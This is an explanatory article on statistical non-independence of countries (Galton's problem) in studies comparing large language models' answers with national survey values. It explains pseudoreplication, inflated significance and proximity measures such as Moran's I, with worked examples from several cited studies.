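# Non-independent countries in cross-cultural studies of AI values

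## Why countries are not separate observations

Researchers want to know whose answers about religion, family, politics and morality resemble those of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They usually put the questions of an international opinion survey to a model and give each country an alignment score, which measures how closely the model's answers match those of the country's population. In many studies, they then treat the countries as data points and test whether the score rises significantly with, say, national income or internet use. The test is sound only if the countries are independent cases, and they are not, because countries share ancestors, languages, borders and institutions. Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty in the 1880s, when they began to count customs across societies. They now call it Galton's problem.

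### How countries become data points

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is a typical recent example. Jian and colleagues had nine open-source models answer 160 survey questions as imaginary people, each described by a country and two traits out of gender, age, education and income. For each question, they compared the distribution of a model's answers with that of real people who fit the description. The similarity score was one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They averaged these scores for each of 59 countries and correlated the averages with GDP per capita, internet use, an innovation index, indicators of governance and measures of national culture. Most models simulated people from richer, better connected and better governed countries more accurately.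 Jian and colleagues treat these correlations as descriptive rather than causal, but they test them for statistical significance.

*Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) includes a similar analysis. Its scatter plots have one point per country and a straight line through the points, with p-values below 0.001 for the link between a model's prediction error and a country's internet use or income.

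Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) note in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* that the human data in these comparisons most often come from the World Values Survey, which has repeatedly measured values in representative national samples since 1981. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covers 66 countries and territories, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, scored models against all 66 on 144 of the survey's questions.

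Studies also often use two summaries of national culture. The Inglehart–Welzel map uses ten survey questions to place each country on two axes, one from traditional to secular values and one from survival values (economic and physical security first) to self-expression. A model can be placed on the map by answering the same questions. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) measures cultural bias as the straight-line distance between the model's point and a country's point. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede's dimensions give each country a score on six scales: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

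Surveying more people in a country makes its score more precise but does not increase the number of countries in the study. Jian and colleagues had 2,420 demographic subgroups but only 59 values of GDP per capita. Counting the subgroups as 2,420 separate pieces of evidence about income would be pseudoreplication, which means treating repeated measurements of one case as separate cases. Most researchers would spot that mistake. Galton's problem is a similar mistake, treating related countries as independent cases, and is much harder to see.

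### Tylor's table and Galton's objection

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* to the Anthropological Institute in London, which published it the next year. Tylor had collected the marriage and descent rules of about 350 peoples and wanted to show that anthropology could be an exact science. He looked for "adhesions", his term for customs that occur together more often than chance would explain.

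One of the customs was avoidance, in which a husband may not look at his wife's relatives, speak to them or say their names. Tylor found it among 45 peoples, and among eight more where the avoidance was mutual. Another was teknonymy, the naming of a parent after the child, which a little over 30 peoples practiced. For example, the Bechuana of southern Africa called the missionary Moffat "father of Mary". The two customs occurred together 14 times, and Tylor estimated that chance might have produced four. Teknonymy also occurred 22 times among peoples where the husband lived with his wife's family, compared with an expected 11.

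If 45 of 350 peoples practise avoidance, and avoidance has nothing to do with teknonymy, then about four of the thirty teknonymous peoples should practise it (30 × 45/350). Fourteen or more would occur by chance less than once in a hundred thousand tries. Tylor attributed such excesses to "causes acting over the whole range of mankind", and he inferred from his tables a general sequence from a maternal stage of society to a paternal one.

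Francis Galton, who had just invented the statistical method of correlation, was in the audience. In *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'*, he asked how far the customs of the different peoples were independent. Some tribes might have got their customs from a common source, which would make those customs "duplicate copies of the same original" (quoted in Bromham and Yaxley, 2023, *Neighbours and relatives*). He also advised looking at where the peoples lived on a map.

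To see how much the objection could weaken Tylor's evidence, suppose that eleven of the fourteen peoples with both customs had branched off from a single people that already had both. The customs would then have come together only once in that family, so the eleven would count as one case. That leaves 340 peoples, of whom 20 have teknonymy, 35 have avoidance and four have both. Chance alone would now produce about two peoples with both, and it would produce four or more about one time in seven. Tylor's evidence for a universal cause would be gone even if all his facts about each people were right.

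The anthropologist Raoul Naroll later gave Galton's problem its name. The problem is that societies that resemble each other through common descent or borrowing are not independent evidence about what causes a trait. Biologists have the same problem with related species, and Darwin already knew of it, as *Parasites and politics* recounts. Researchers in both fields must distinguish historical associations, in which two traits were passed on together, from functional ones, in which one trait causes the other.

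### Where the resemblance comes from

Countries that are far apart can still be non-independent because of shared descent, meaning that they inherited traits from a common ancestral society. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) gives the example of Tonga and Tuvalu, which lie more than 1,500 kilometres apart but have similar languages and customs because both inherited them from a Polynesian population that lived over a thousand years ago. Settler states resemble their colonizers for the same reason, since English, French, Spanish and Portuguese settlers took their institutions, norms and values with them to the Americas.

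Diffusion is the spread of a trait from one society to another by contact. It happens mostly between neighbours, though flight routes and social media now connect distant countries too. The societies don't need to share a common ancestor.

Neighbours can also be alike because they live in the same kind of place, even if they have learned nothing from each other. Zambia and Tanzania have similarly rugged terrain, and economists have used that to explain part of the similarity in their development. A shared environment can easily produce links between climate and culture. Across 527 languages, Bromham and Yaxley found that tonal languages, in which pitch changes the meaning of a word, are more common where the air is humid (p = 0.001). One serious hypothesis is that dry air makes precise tones harder to produce. But tonal languages cluster in the humid regions of sub-Saharan Africa, East Asia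 and South East Asia, and once Bromham and Yaxley accounted for the distances between languages, humidity no longer predicted tone. The hypothesis may still be true, but this correlation is not evidence for it.

Empires, churches and political blocs make countries alike by giving them common institutions. Estonia and Kazakhstan are far apart and their main languages belong to different families, but until 1991 they had the same government, schools and economic plan. Claessens and colleagues list colonial and post-communist status among the other ties a study may have to control for.

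The samples in AI value studies contain all of these ties at once. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) covers four frontier models and thirteen countries, chosen to represent widely spoken languages. Nine of the thirteen fall into three groups that share a language: Egypt, Jordan and Morocco (Arabic); Britain, Kenya and the United States (English); and Argentina, Colombia and Mexico (Spanish). That choice is reasonable for a study of prompting in different languages, but a correlation between the results and national wealth would rest on much less evidence than thirteen independent countries would provide. The reasons for sharing a language also differ, both between groups and within them. English came to the United States mainly through settlers and to Kenya through British rule.

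Neighbouring countries also tend to share cultural ancestry, so it is often impossible to tell whether proximity or ancestry explains their similarity. The Scandinavian countries, for example, share both a cold climate and a cultural heritage. Statisticians call it autocorrelation when related or nearby cases tend to have similar values on the same variable, whatever the cause.

### IKEA stores and Nobel prizes

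Countries with more IKEA stores have won more Nobel prizes, and the correlation is statistically significant, but nobody thinks the stores cause the prizes. Bromham and Yaxley explain that both are concentrated in northern Europe for historical reasons. Each northern European country in the sample adds another point with many stores and many prizes, so the plot begins to look like a trend. Yet these points largely repeat a single coincidence, which is that IKEA developed in a part of the world that also has old universities and many laureates.

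That example is harmless because its causal story is absurd, but similar correlations get published when the story is plausible. One published correlation, across 25 countries, links the frequency of beards to parasites, on the theory that a beard advertises health where disease is common. Bromham and Yaxley found that beards correlate even more strongly with the number of nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, and with belief in the devil, so the correlation with parasites is not statistical evidence for preferring that explanation. GDP per capita, a common predictor in AI value studies, is especially prone to this problem. It is similar among neighbouring countries, and it correlates significantly with cheese consumption, Olympic medals and belief in the devil.

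Alignment scores cluster by region, which is a problem for treating countries as separate observations. Jian and colleagues report higher accuracy for Australia, North America and Europe and lower accuracy for Middle Eastern countries such as Egypt, Jordan and Iraq. These blocs also differ in income, governance and individualism, so any of these traits will correlate with the score, as would, probably, other regional differences that have no effect on it. An effect of wealth is plausible because rich and well-connected countries produce more of the text from which models learn. But that support comes from knowledge about training data, and the p-value adds less to it than it seems to.

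### Standard errors, p-values and independence

An estimate would vary a little from sample to sample, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. With countries, the other samples are imaginary and represent other ways history might have gone. For the average of n independent observations, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the observations, so four times as many observations halve it. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no relationship. Researchers who call a result significant when p is below 0.05 accept a false positive rate of 5%, meaning they should get a significant result in 5% of cases where no relationship exists.

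The √n applies only if the countries are independent, because averaging partly cancels the accidents of individual countries but not those they share. A correlation of 0.25 between alignment and some national trait in 59 countries has a p-value of about 0.056, just short of significance. If every country is entered in the spreadsheet twice, the correlation is still 0.25, but the software counts 118 cases and returns a p-value of about 0.006. The extra rows add no information, because they are all what Galton called duplicate copies.

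Real countries are imperfect copies, and the error is smaller but of the same kind. What has to be independent in a regression is the residuals, the part of each country's score that the predictor leaves unexplained. If income accounted for the whole likeness between Sweden's and Norway's alignment scores, the ordinary standard error would be fine. Usually something is left over. When countries fall into groups of equal size m, the true variance of a regression slope exceeds the one that the software reports by a factor of about

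1 + (m − 1) × ρₓ × ρₑ

where ρₓ is the correlation between members of a group on the predictor and ρₑ the correlation between their residuals. With 60 countries in ten groups of six, and both correlations at 0.5, the factor is 1 + 5 × 0.25 = 2.25. The true standard error is then 1.5 times the reported one, and a test with a nominal 5% false positive rate has an actual rate of about 19%. Put another way, the 60 countries carry only as much information as some smaller number of fully independent ones, the effective number of countries.

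The formula also shows why dependence usually, but not always, makes intervals too narrow. If the predictor has no pattern across groups, ρₓ is zero and dependence does not distort the interval. If the predictor varies mainly within groups, ρₓ is negative and the reported interval can even be too wide. But income, governance, individualism and alignment scores all cluster by region, so reported intervals are normally too narrow. Correcting for multiple testing does not fix this. Jian and colleagues adjust their p-values for the large number of correlations they test, which is good practice, but they still calculate each p-value as if the 59 countries were independent.

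If the historical accidents that neighbouring countries share are unrelated to the predictor, the estimated slope is still right on average over many imagined histories, and only its precision is overstated. But a study observes only one history, and two traits that spread geographically are likely to show a much larger correlation by chance than two traits that change at random. *Linguistic Diversity and Traffic Accidents* makes this point about cultural data in general.

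Non-independence is a worse problem when shared history affects both the predictor and the outcome. British settlement, for example, left several countries both rich and English-speaking, and models learn from a great deal of English text. In a regression of alignment on income alone, the estimated effect of income would include part of the effect of language, and adding more countries with the same history would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Bromham and Yaxley accept the comparison but think spatial dependence is worse than the textbook case, because it affects virtually every cultural variable and also violates the test's assumption of independence. For the same reason, adding latitude or region to the regression is not guaranteed to fix the problem, and Claessens and colleagues found that most cross-national studies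 do not include even these controls.

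## Which findings of an AI value study need independent countries

A study of AI values usually draws several kinds of conclusion from the same table of countries, and only some of them need the countries to be independent. The finding that a model answers more like Finns than like Jordanians would still hold if Finland and Sweden were identical. Independence matters for the claim that models fit rich countries better, because the strength of that claim depends on how many separate cases show the pattern.

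| Claim | Example | What it assumes about countries |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from one named country | GPT-4o's answers lie 4.10 map units from Jordan's | Nothing |
| Nearest country | Finland is the closest match to GPT-4o | Nothing for the ranking, but close relatives of the winner do not confirm it |
| Count or average over countries | Naming the country in the prompt helped for 71% of countries | Independent countries, if the figure is to hold beyond those on the list |
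| WEIRD contrast | Models fit Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries better than others | Independent countries within each group |
| Comparison of distances between countries | Countries that are close in a survey are also close in the model | Independent countries, and a test that allows for each country entering many pairs |
| Correlation with a national trait | Models simulate richer countries more accurately | Independent residuals |

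The last row is the case that the standard-error formula above was built for, and Jian and colleagues' correlations with income belong there.

### One country, or the nearest one

A model's distance from one country depends on the country's survey answers and the model's answers. The survey answers are fairly precise with a thousand or more respondents, but the model's answers often aren't. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked twelve models the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map and varied the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative. Mistral-7B moved by 2.41 map units, about as far as some countries are from each other, while Qwen2.5-3B moved by only 0.11. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise from wording and random seeds exceeded the spread between models. Using more countries, or more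 independent ones, would not make the models' answers more precise.

Finding the nearest country is also a matter of arithmetic, but it is easy to read too much into the result. Tao, Viberg and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden (0.24), Norway (0.58) and Denmark (0.74). These three countries sit close together on the map, so a point near one is likely to be near the others, and the three distances are not separate pieces of evidence for Scandinavian values. The nearest country also depends on which countries were surveyed, and a model that lands in a densely surveyed region always has some country close by. Nguyen and Ahmad required complete data on all ten questions, which left them 88 countries instead of the 107 that Tao and colleagues used. The countries they lost were mainly European, in the part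 of the map where the models' nearest neighbours are. It is safer to report the region and the distance than to name a single country, especially when the margin is as small as GPT-4o's, which was 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra.

### What 71% of countries means

Tao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024, all since superseded. They asked each model to answer first as an average human being, then as an average human being born and living in a named country, and measured how far its answers were from that country's real position each time. Naming the country brought GPT-4o closer for 71% of the 107 countries and territories, GPT-4 for 78% and GPT-4-turbo for 81%. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. They compared the two sets of distances with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired changes centre on zero, and got p < 0.001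 for every model.

The 71% needs no significance test as a description of the 107 countries. The p-value, however, treats them as 107 separate trials, and the changes follow regional lines. GPT-4o's default answers already resembled those of north-western Europe, so distances there had little room to fall and much more room to rise. Finland, Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland were four of the five countries that worsened most (the fifth was Taiwan). Finland's distance rose from 0.20 to 2.43, while Jordan's fell from 4.10 to 0.36. The percentage therefore depends partly on how many countries each region contributes. If 19 countries dropped out, as happened under Nguyen and Ahmad's stricter rule, the 71% could become anything from 65% to 86%, depending on which 19.

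Dependence between countries increases the variance of an average by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of countries in each group and ρ is the correlation between the changes of two countries in the same group. This is the formula for a regression slope with ρₓ set to 1, because an average gives every country the same weight. If the 107 countries fell into groups of about thirteen with a correlation of 0.3, the factor would be 4.6 and the effective number of countries about 23. In a simple test of whether more than half of countries improve, GPT-4o's 71% is significant at the 5% level only with about 22 or more independent countries, so its result would be borderline. GPT-4-turbo's 81% would need only about ten.

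The fall in average distance looks more robust. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Michalak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with five open-weight models. Naming the country reduced the average distance for all five, by between 0.81 and 1.38 units, with 95% intervals of at most ±0.20. Dependence of the size just supposed would roughly double those intervals, but the improvement would still be clear. The replication tests more models, but it uses the same surveys of largely the same countries. A better questionnaire score also doesn't guarantee better answers elsewhere. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that cultural role-play improved models' match on Hofstede's questionnaire but did not consistently improve their answers to open-ended questions.

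When a study covers few countries, a quick check is to recalculate the p-value with each language counted once. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* found that, in all thirteen countries, GPT-5.4 did better when asked to predict how someone from the country would answer than when asked to play that person. The p-value is about 0.0002 if the countries are independent, and still only 0.016 if each of the seven languages counts once. The result is weaker for Qwen3, which did better with prediction in eleven of the thirteen countries. Its p-value is 0.02 if the countries are independent, but six out of seven languages would give 0.125.

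### A WEIRD contrast and 4,186 distances

Comparing WEIRD countries with the rest is a regression on a national trait that takes only two values. The trait is an unfavourable one because nearly all WEIRD countries are in western Europe or descend from its settlers, so related countries almost always have the same value and ρₓ is close to 1. Adding Denmark to a sample that has Sweden and Norway does little to show that being WEIRD matters, rather than having a Christian past or a language with a large presence on the internet.

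The contrast is central to *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026). They asked GPT-4o-mini, in the languages of each country's survey, how justifiable thirteen kinds of behaviour are, from fare-dodging to abortion. The model's answers matched the population's best in English-speaking and western European countries. They then calculated the distance between each pair of countries, once from the survey and once from the model's answers. WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the survey, while distances within each group were slightly larger, except between countries that share a language. Most of the convergence came from questions on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex.

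The prompts varied the language but never named the country. Vicario and colleagues averaged ten answers per question and language, then weighted the languages by their share of the interviews in each country. Twelve Latin American countries and territories held all their interviews in Spanish, so they received identical model scores. Seven countries that interviewed only in Arabic also received identical scores. In total, 32 of the 92 countries share seven sets of scores, which makes them literally what Galton called "duplicate copies". Mexico and Nicaragua, for example, have a distance of zero in the model's answers because of this design, which explains the exception for countries that share a language. For findings about the model's side of the comparison, the cases are languages, and there are at most 67 distinct sets of scores before any allowance for related languages or cultures.

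Vicario and colleagues present these results as maps, matrices and scatter plots rather than significance tests. The countries' non-independence does not cast doubt on them as a description of one model and 92 countries. The broader conclusion that multilingual models make moral views more similar needs more evidence, because it generalizes to other models and to the effect of language, and the number of countries provides little evidence about either.

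A further problem is that distances between countries are not independent of one another. Ninety-two countries make 4,186 pairs, and each country is in 91 of them. If Jordan's survey happened to be unrepresentative, all 91 of its distances would be wrong. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It recorded the internal state of three models when a prompt named a country, and measured how far apart the countries' average states were. Across 43 countries, which make 903 pairs, these distances correlated with distances in the World Values Survey at 0.34, 0.28 and 0.52. A correlation of 0.28 would have a p-value below one in a quadrillion across 903 independent cases, but about 0.07 across 43.

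Neither figure is quite right for a table of distances between countries. Researchers usually use a Mantel test, which shuffles the country labels many times and counts how often the shuffled tables correlate as strongly as the real ones. This accounts for each country appearing in many distances, but not for shared descent. Shuffling treats every assignment of values to countries as equally likely, but Norway was more likely to have values like Sweden's than like Jordan's.

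### 840 responses from ten countries

Some studies have the simpler problem of pseudoreplication. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, such as an unwanted arranged marriage and a job abroad that would mean leaving ageing parents. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the user's country derived from the World Values Survey, and found the advice to be 0.76 points more individualist than the population on average (t = 15.65, n = 840).

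Each of the 840 rows is a combination of country, dilemma, model and prompt version, not a separate user, culture or dilemma. The United States has 30 rows, one for each pairing of dilemma and model. The other nine countries have 90 each, because the models received every dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with the country named, and in English with the country named. Nigeria's local language is English, so its second and third versions are identical, and its first is the same as the American baseline. The survey data consist of only 50 numbers, from five questions for each of the ten countries.

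Averaging within each country first, using the audit's tables, gives ten gaps, from −0.43 for Japan to about +1.86 for Nigeria. Their mean is 0.75 (t ≈ 3.9 on nine degrees of freedom, p ≈ 0.004). The individualist lean is still significant, but its 95% interval is about 0.3 to 1.2, whereas the interval calculated from the 840 rows is 0.66 to 0.85. This analysis still treats China, Japan and South Korea as unrelated. It also ignores uncertainty from the choice of the ten dilemmas, although the gap varies from +1.85 for a wife's career to −0.26 for challenging a manager.

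Jeripity Venkata checked for clustering with models that allow for repeated dilemmas or countries, and the result for Claude remained significant (z between 3.86 and 6.81). But in the appendix, Jeripity Venkata calls the original t-test "conservative" on the ground that inflated degrees of freedom make rejection harder. Repeated rows actually make rejection easier, because they shrink the standard error.

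The rows can support the claim that the models' advice scored higher than the survey figures on these dilemmas, with these judges. They also suit comparisons within a country, such as whether Claude's advice changes when the same dilemma is written in Hindi rather than English, because the country serves as its own control. They can't show whether the models' advice reflects differences between countries. Jeripity Venkata tested that separately by ranking the ten countries on both scores, and got correlations of 0.37 to 0.42 with p-values of 0.23 to 0.29. With ten countries, a correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so the test provides almost no evidence either way.

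The abstract nevertheless claims that the gap is largest for Nigeria and India, "where the cultural distance is widest". But the tables imply larger gaps for Russia (1.19), China (1.16) and Brazil (0.89) than for India (0.82). Even if a model gave everyone the same advice, the gap would be largest where the survey score is lowest, because the gap is the model's score minus the survey score.

The survey scores also have problems that correcting for dependence can't fix. China's score for authority is exactly 1.00 and Mexico's is exactly 5.00. Jeripity Venkata attributes such values to the theoretical ends of the scale, but a national average can reach the end of a scale only if every respondent gives the same extreme answer. More likely, the scores were rescaled so that the lowest country got 1 and the highest got 5, in which case each country's gap depends on which other countries are in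 the comparison. The question numbers also don't match their labels. The audit takes attitudes to divorce from question 45 and gender roles from question 75. In Vicario and colleagues' list, divorce is question 185, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* classes question 45 under traditional authority and question 75 under institutional trust. Unless these are misprints, the audit compared advice about marriage with opinions about something else.

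### When the sample is nearly every country

One objection is that the countries in these studies are a census, not a sample, and so have no sampling error, since the World Values Survey has covered 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population. This is correct for descriptive claims. The standard error for a sample of n from a population of N contains the factor √((N − n)/(N − 1)), which is zero when n = N. GPT-4o improved for 76 of these 107 countries, and the only uncertainty in that count comes from the respondents and the prompts. But anyone who takes this view should also drop the p-values, because a Wilcoxon test across countries has no purpose if there is nothing beyond them to infer.

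The population figure also makes coverage look more complete than it is. Tao and colleagues had data on 112 countries but had to drop Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan because of missing answers. All five have Muslim majorities, and the models' default answers were furthest from those of African and Islamic countries.

The objection fails for claims about causes. Whether wealth improves alignment depends on what would happen if a country were richer, and data from every country would still cover only the one history that occurred. Even if Tylor had collected the marriage customs of every people on earth, Galton could still have asked whether those customs arose independently.

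It also fails for cultures that no survey has reached. Advice to name the culture in a prompt is meant for Kurds and Roma as well as for the 107 countries on the map. Some researchers test this generalization directly by setting countries aside. Eren and colleagues used a program to optimize prompt wording on 80% of countries and measured the result on the remaining 20%, and Arif and colleagues report that their fine-tuning also worked for countries absent from the training examples. This is much better than testing on the training countries. But if the split ignores shared descent, a held-out Norway will usually have Sweden or Denmark in the training set, and success shows that the method transfers to related countries. Setting aside whole regions would be a harder test, and closer to the case of a culture the researchers know nothing about.

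### Does dependence matter outside regressions?

Conway, Woodard and colleagues (2022) raise a narrower objection in *How culturally unique are pandemic effects?*, a psychological study of the COVID-19 pandemic in 19 countries. They concede that they did not account for the non-independence of nations, but argue that it matters mostly when researchers regress one national variable on another. Their main question was instead whether relationships such as that between a person's age and distress differ from country to country. They suggest that non-independence might even hide such differences, because neighbouring countries resemble each other.

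Correlated countries do look more alike than independent ones would. When the average correlation between countries is ρ, the expected variance in the sample is σ²(1 − ρ) rather than σ². This is relevant to AI studies, many of which ask whether a prompt works equally well everywhere. But the same correlation makes the average over countries less certain, since its variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With 19 countries and a ρ of 0.2, a study would understate the variance between countries by a fifth, while the true variance of the average would be 4.6 times σ²/n, the figure for independent countries. Dependence can therefore hide differences between cultures and, in the same data, make a shared effect look better established than it is. The second problem applies both to Conway and colleagues' conclusion that young people and women suffered more distress across cultures and to a claim that some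 prompt helps on average.

Conway and colleagues also ran the kind of analysis they consider risky, correlating the strength of these relationships with national traits such as inequality and GDP per capita. They assigned each of the 14,133 participants the values for their country. Almost every correlation was significant at the 0.001 level, including one of 0.20 between GDP per capita and the strength of the link between age and perceived threat. With 19 independent countries, a correlation of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.4. The researchers call these tests exploratory and urge caution in interpreting them.

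## Measuring resemblance and counting the effective number of countries

The calculations so far have assumed how strongly countries resemble one another, for example with a correlation of 0.3 within groups of thirteen. Researchers can estimate such figures by starting with a proximity matrix, a table of how close each pair of countries is in distance, language or another tie. They then check whether closer countries have more similar results on the study's variables, and calculate how many independent countries would provide as much information as the sample.

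### Distance between capitals and between languages

Claessens and colleagues built two matrices covering 269 nations. For the first, they measured the distance between capital cities over the earth's surface, took its logarithm, rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted them from 1. The closest pair scores 1 and the most distant pair scores 0. Because of the logarithm, increasing the distance from 100 to 1,000 kilometres lowers the score as much as increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000. If the nearest capitals were 10 kilometres apart and the farthest 20,000, a pair 500 kilometres apart would score 0.49 and one 5,000 apart would score 0.18.

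The distance between capitals can misrepresent how close large countries are. Russia borders China, but Moscow is almost 6,000 kilometres from Beijing. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) compared four measures of distance, two of which average the distances between countries' largest cities, weighted by population. The choice of measure mattered little in their data, as all four correlated weakly (0.21 to 0.29) with how much a country's survey answers differ from those of the United States.

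The second matrix uses language as a stand-in for shared descent. People learn their language from others, mostly from the previous generation, so related languages usually point to related societies. Claessens and colleagues took the family trees in Glottolog, a catalogue of the world's languages, and joined them at a single root. The proximity of two languages is

s = (n_r − n_i) / n_r

where n_r is the number of steps on the longest path from any language up to the root, and n_i is the number on the longest path up to the two languages' most recent common ancestor. If the path to the root has 20 steps and the path to the common ancestor has 5, the proximity is 15/20, or 0.75. Languages from different families meet only at the root and score 0. The tree has no dates, so the steps count branchings rather than years, and a family that linguists have subdivided finely will look deeper than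 one they have studied less.

Most countries have several languages, so a second formula averages over them:

w = Σ Σ p_j × q_k × s_jk

Here p_j is the share of the first country's people who speak language j, q_k is the share of the second country's people who speak language k, and the sums run over every pair of languages. So w is the expected proximity between the languages of two people picked at random, one from each country. Suppose 60% of one country speaks Dutch and 40% French, everyone in the other speaks French, and Dutch and French have a proximity of 0.25. Then w = 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55.

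By the same formula, the bilingual country has a proximity of 0.64 to itself, because two of its people may speak different languages. This is a reasonable description of the country, but it cannot be used in a statistical model, where every country must correlate perfectly with itself. In a tutorial for the statistical language R, Claessens therefore sets each country's distance from itself to zero, divides all distances by the largest in the sample and subtracts the results from one. These proximities depend on which countries are in the sample, so a study should report its own matrix rather than copy values from another study. The matrix must also be positive definite, meaning that every weighted combination of countries has a variance above zero. Two countries where everyone speaks the same single language break this rule, because the difference between them would have zero variance.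 Adding a very small number to the diagonal usually solves the problem.

Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that language can't be used to distinguish Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States. It also misses some historical ties. Estonia and Kazakhstan were both part of the Soviet Union, but language connects them mainly through their Russian-speaking minorities. A researcher who thinks such a tie matters can add a third matrix, with 1 for pairs of countries that belonged to the same state or empire and 0 for the rest. Claessens and colleagues also suggest using flight routes, social media links and family trees of religions.

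Economists have often used genetic distance in the same way, with odd results. Hong Kong's population is genetically about forty times as far from Britain's as from mainland China's, but its survey answers are about equally far from those of the United States and China.

### Cultural distance from survey answers

Muthukrishna and colleagues measured cultural distance directly, from the answers of 170,247 people in 80 countries to two waves of the World Values Survey. They borrowed a statistic from population genetics, the fixation index or F_ST, which measures how far two populations have separated. Questions take the place of genes and answers the place of gene variants. For each question,

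F_ST = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

where H_T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the same chance for two people from one country, averaged over both countries. If 80% of one country and 40% of another answer yes, and the two count equally, H_T is 0.48 and H_g is 0.40, so F_ST is 0.17. It is 0 when both countries give the same mix of answers and 1 when everyone in one says yes and everyone in the other says no. The distance between two countries is the average over all questions.

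On this measure, Canada is 0.026 from the United States, Britain 0.046, Japan 0.115, Norway 0.124 and Egypt, the farthest, 0.234. Unlike a comparison of national averages, the measure also reflects how divided each country is. Muthukrishna and colleagues merged answers such as "very important" and "rather important" so that national differences in how often people choose extreme answers would not inflate the distances.

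A proximity matrix needs the distance between every pair of countries, which can't be worked out from their distances to a single country. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other. *Methodological concerns*, a reanalysis of psychological replications, used only distances from the United States, updated with newer survey waves.

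*Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* is about distance from the country where psychologists have done most of their research, so measuring distance from a single country suits it. But addressing Galton's problem requires the distance between every pair of countries.

Linguistic distance from the United States hardly predicted cultural distance from it (r = 0.14 on one measure and −0.17 on another), although language is a good guide to values across all pairs of countries. One reason is that Arabic, Japanese and Zulu all belong to different families from English, so a language tree puts them at the same maximum distance from it. Distances from the United States also leave out the useful information that Arabic-speaking countries are close to each other.

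Survey-based distance is convenient for AI value studies because the data are already at hand, but it is circular when the same survey supplies the outcome. A country's alignment score is calculated from its survey answers. Suppose a model gives one fixed set of answers, which puts it at one point on the Inglehart–Welzel map. If two countries lie 0.3 units apart on the map, their distances from the model can't differ by more than 0.3. Countries that are close in a survey-based matrix would therefore have similar alignment scores even if they shared no history.

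Using that matrix as a control creates a second problem. If wealth changes people's values, and their values determine how well a model fits them, then controlling for similarity of values removes part of the effect of wealth that the study wants to estimate. Muthukrishna and colleagues avoided a version of this circularity by dropping two comparisons, with the importance of obedience and of creativity, because those measures came from World Values Survey questions.

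Leaving the outcome's questions out of the matrix helps only to a limited extent, because the remaining questions give similar distances. When Muthukrishna and colleagues used a random half of the questions, the distances from the United States still correlated at 0.95 with those from the full set, and the distances from China at 0.87. Changing the formula does not help either. Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, derived distances from classifiers trained to recognize a respondent's country, but they also used answers from the World Values Survey. Geographic distance and language are safer measures because they come from outside the survey.

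### Moran's I

With a matrix in hand, the next step is to check whether close countries have similar values. The usual statistic is Moran's I:

I = (n / W) × Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of countries, wᵢⱼ is the proximity of countries i and j, W is the sum of the proximities, and x̄ is the average score. The first sum counts each pair of different countries twice, once in each direction. A pair adds to I when both countries score above average or both score below, and subtracts from it when one is above and the other below.

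Take two blocs of three countries, with alignment scores of 6, 7 and 8 in one and 2, 3 and 4 in the other. Members of the same bloc are neighbours, with a proximity of 1, and all other pairs have 0. The average is 5, so the deviations are 1, 2 and 3 in the first bloc and −3, −2 and −1 in the second. Their squares add up to 28. The products within the first bloc are 2, 3 and 6, which make 11, or 22 when each pair counts in both directions. The second bloc also gives 22. There are 12 neighbour links in all, so

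I = (6/12) × (44/28) = 0.79

Without autocorrelation, the expected value is −1/(n − 1), here −0.20. It is slightly negative because deviations from the mean add up to zero, so if one country is above the mean, the others are on average below it.

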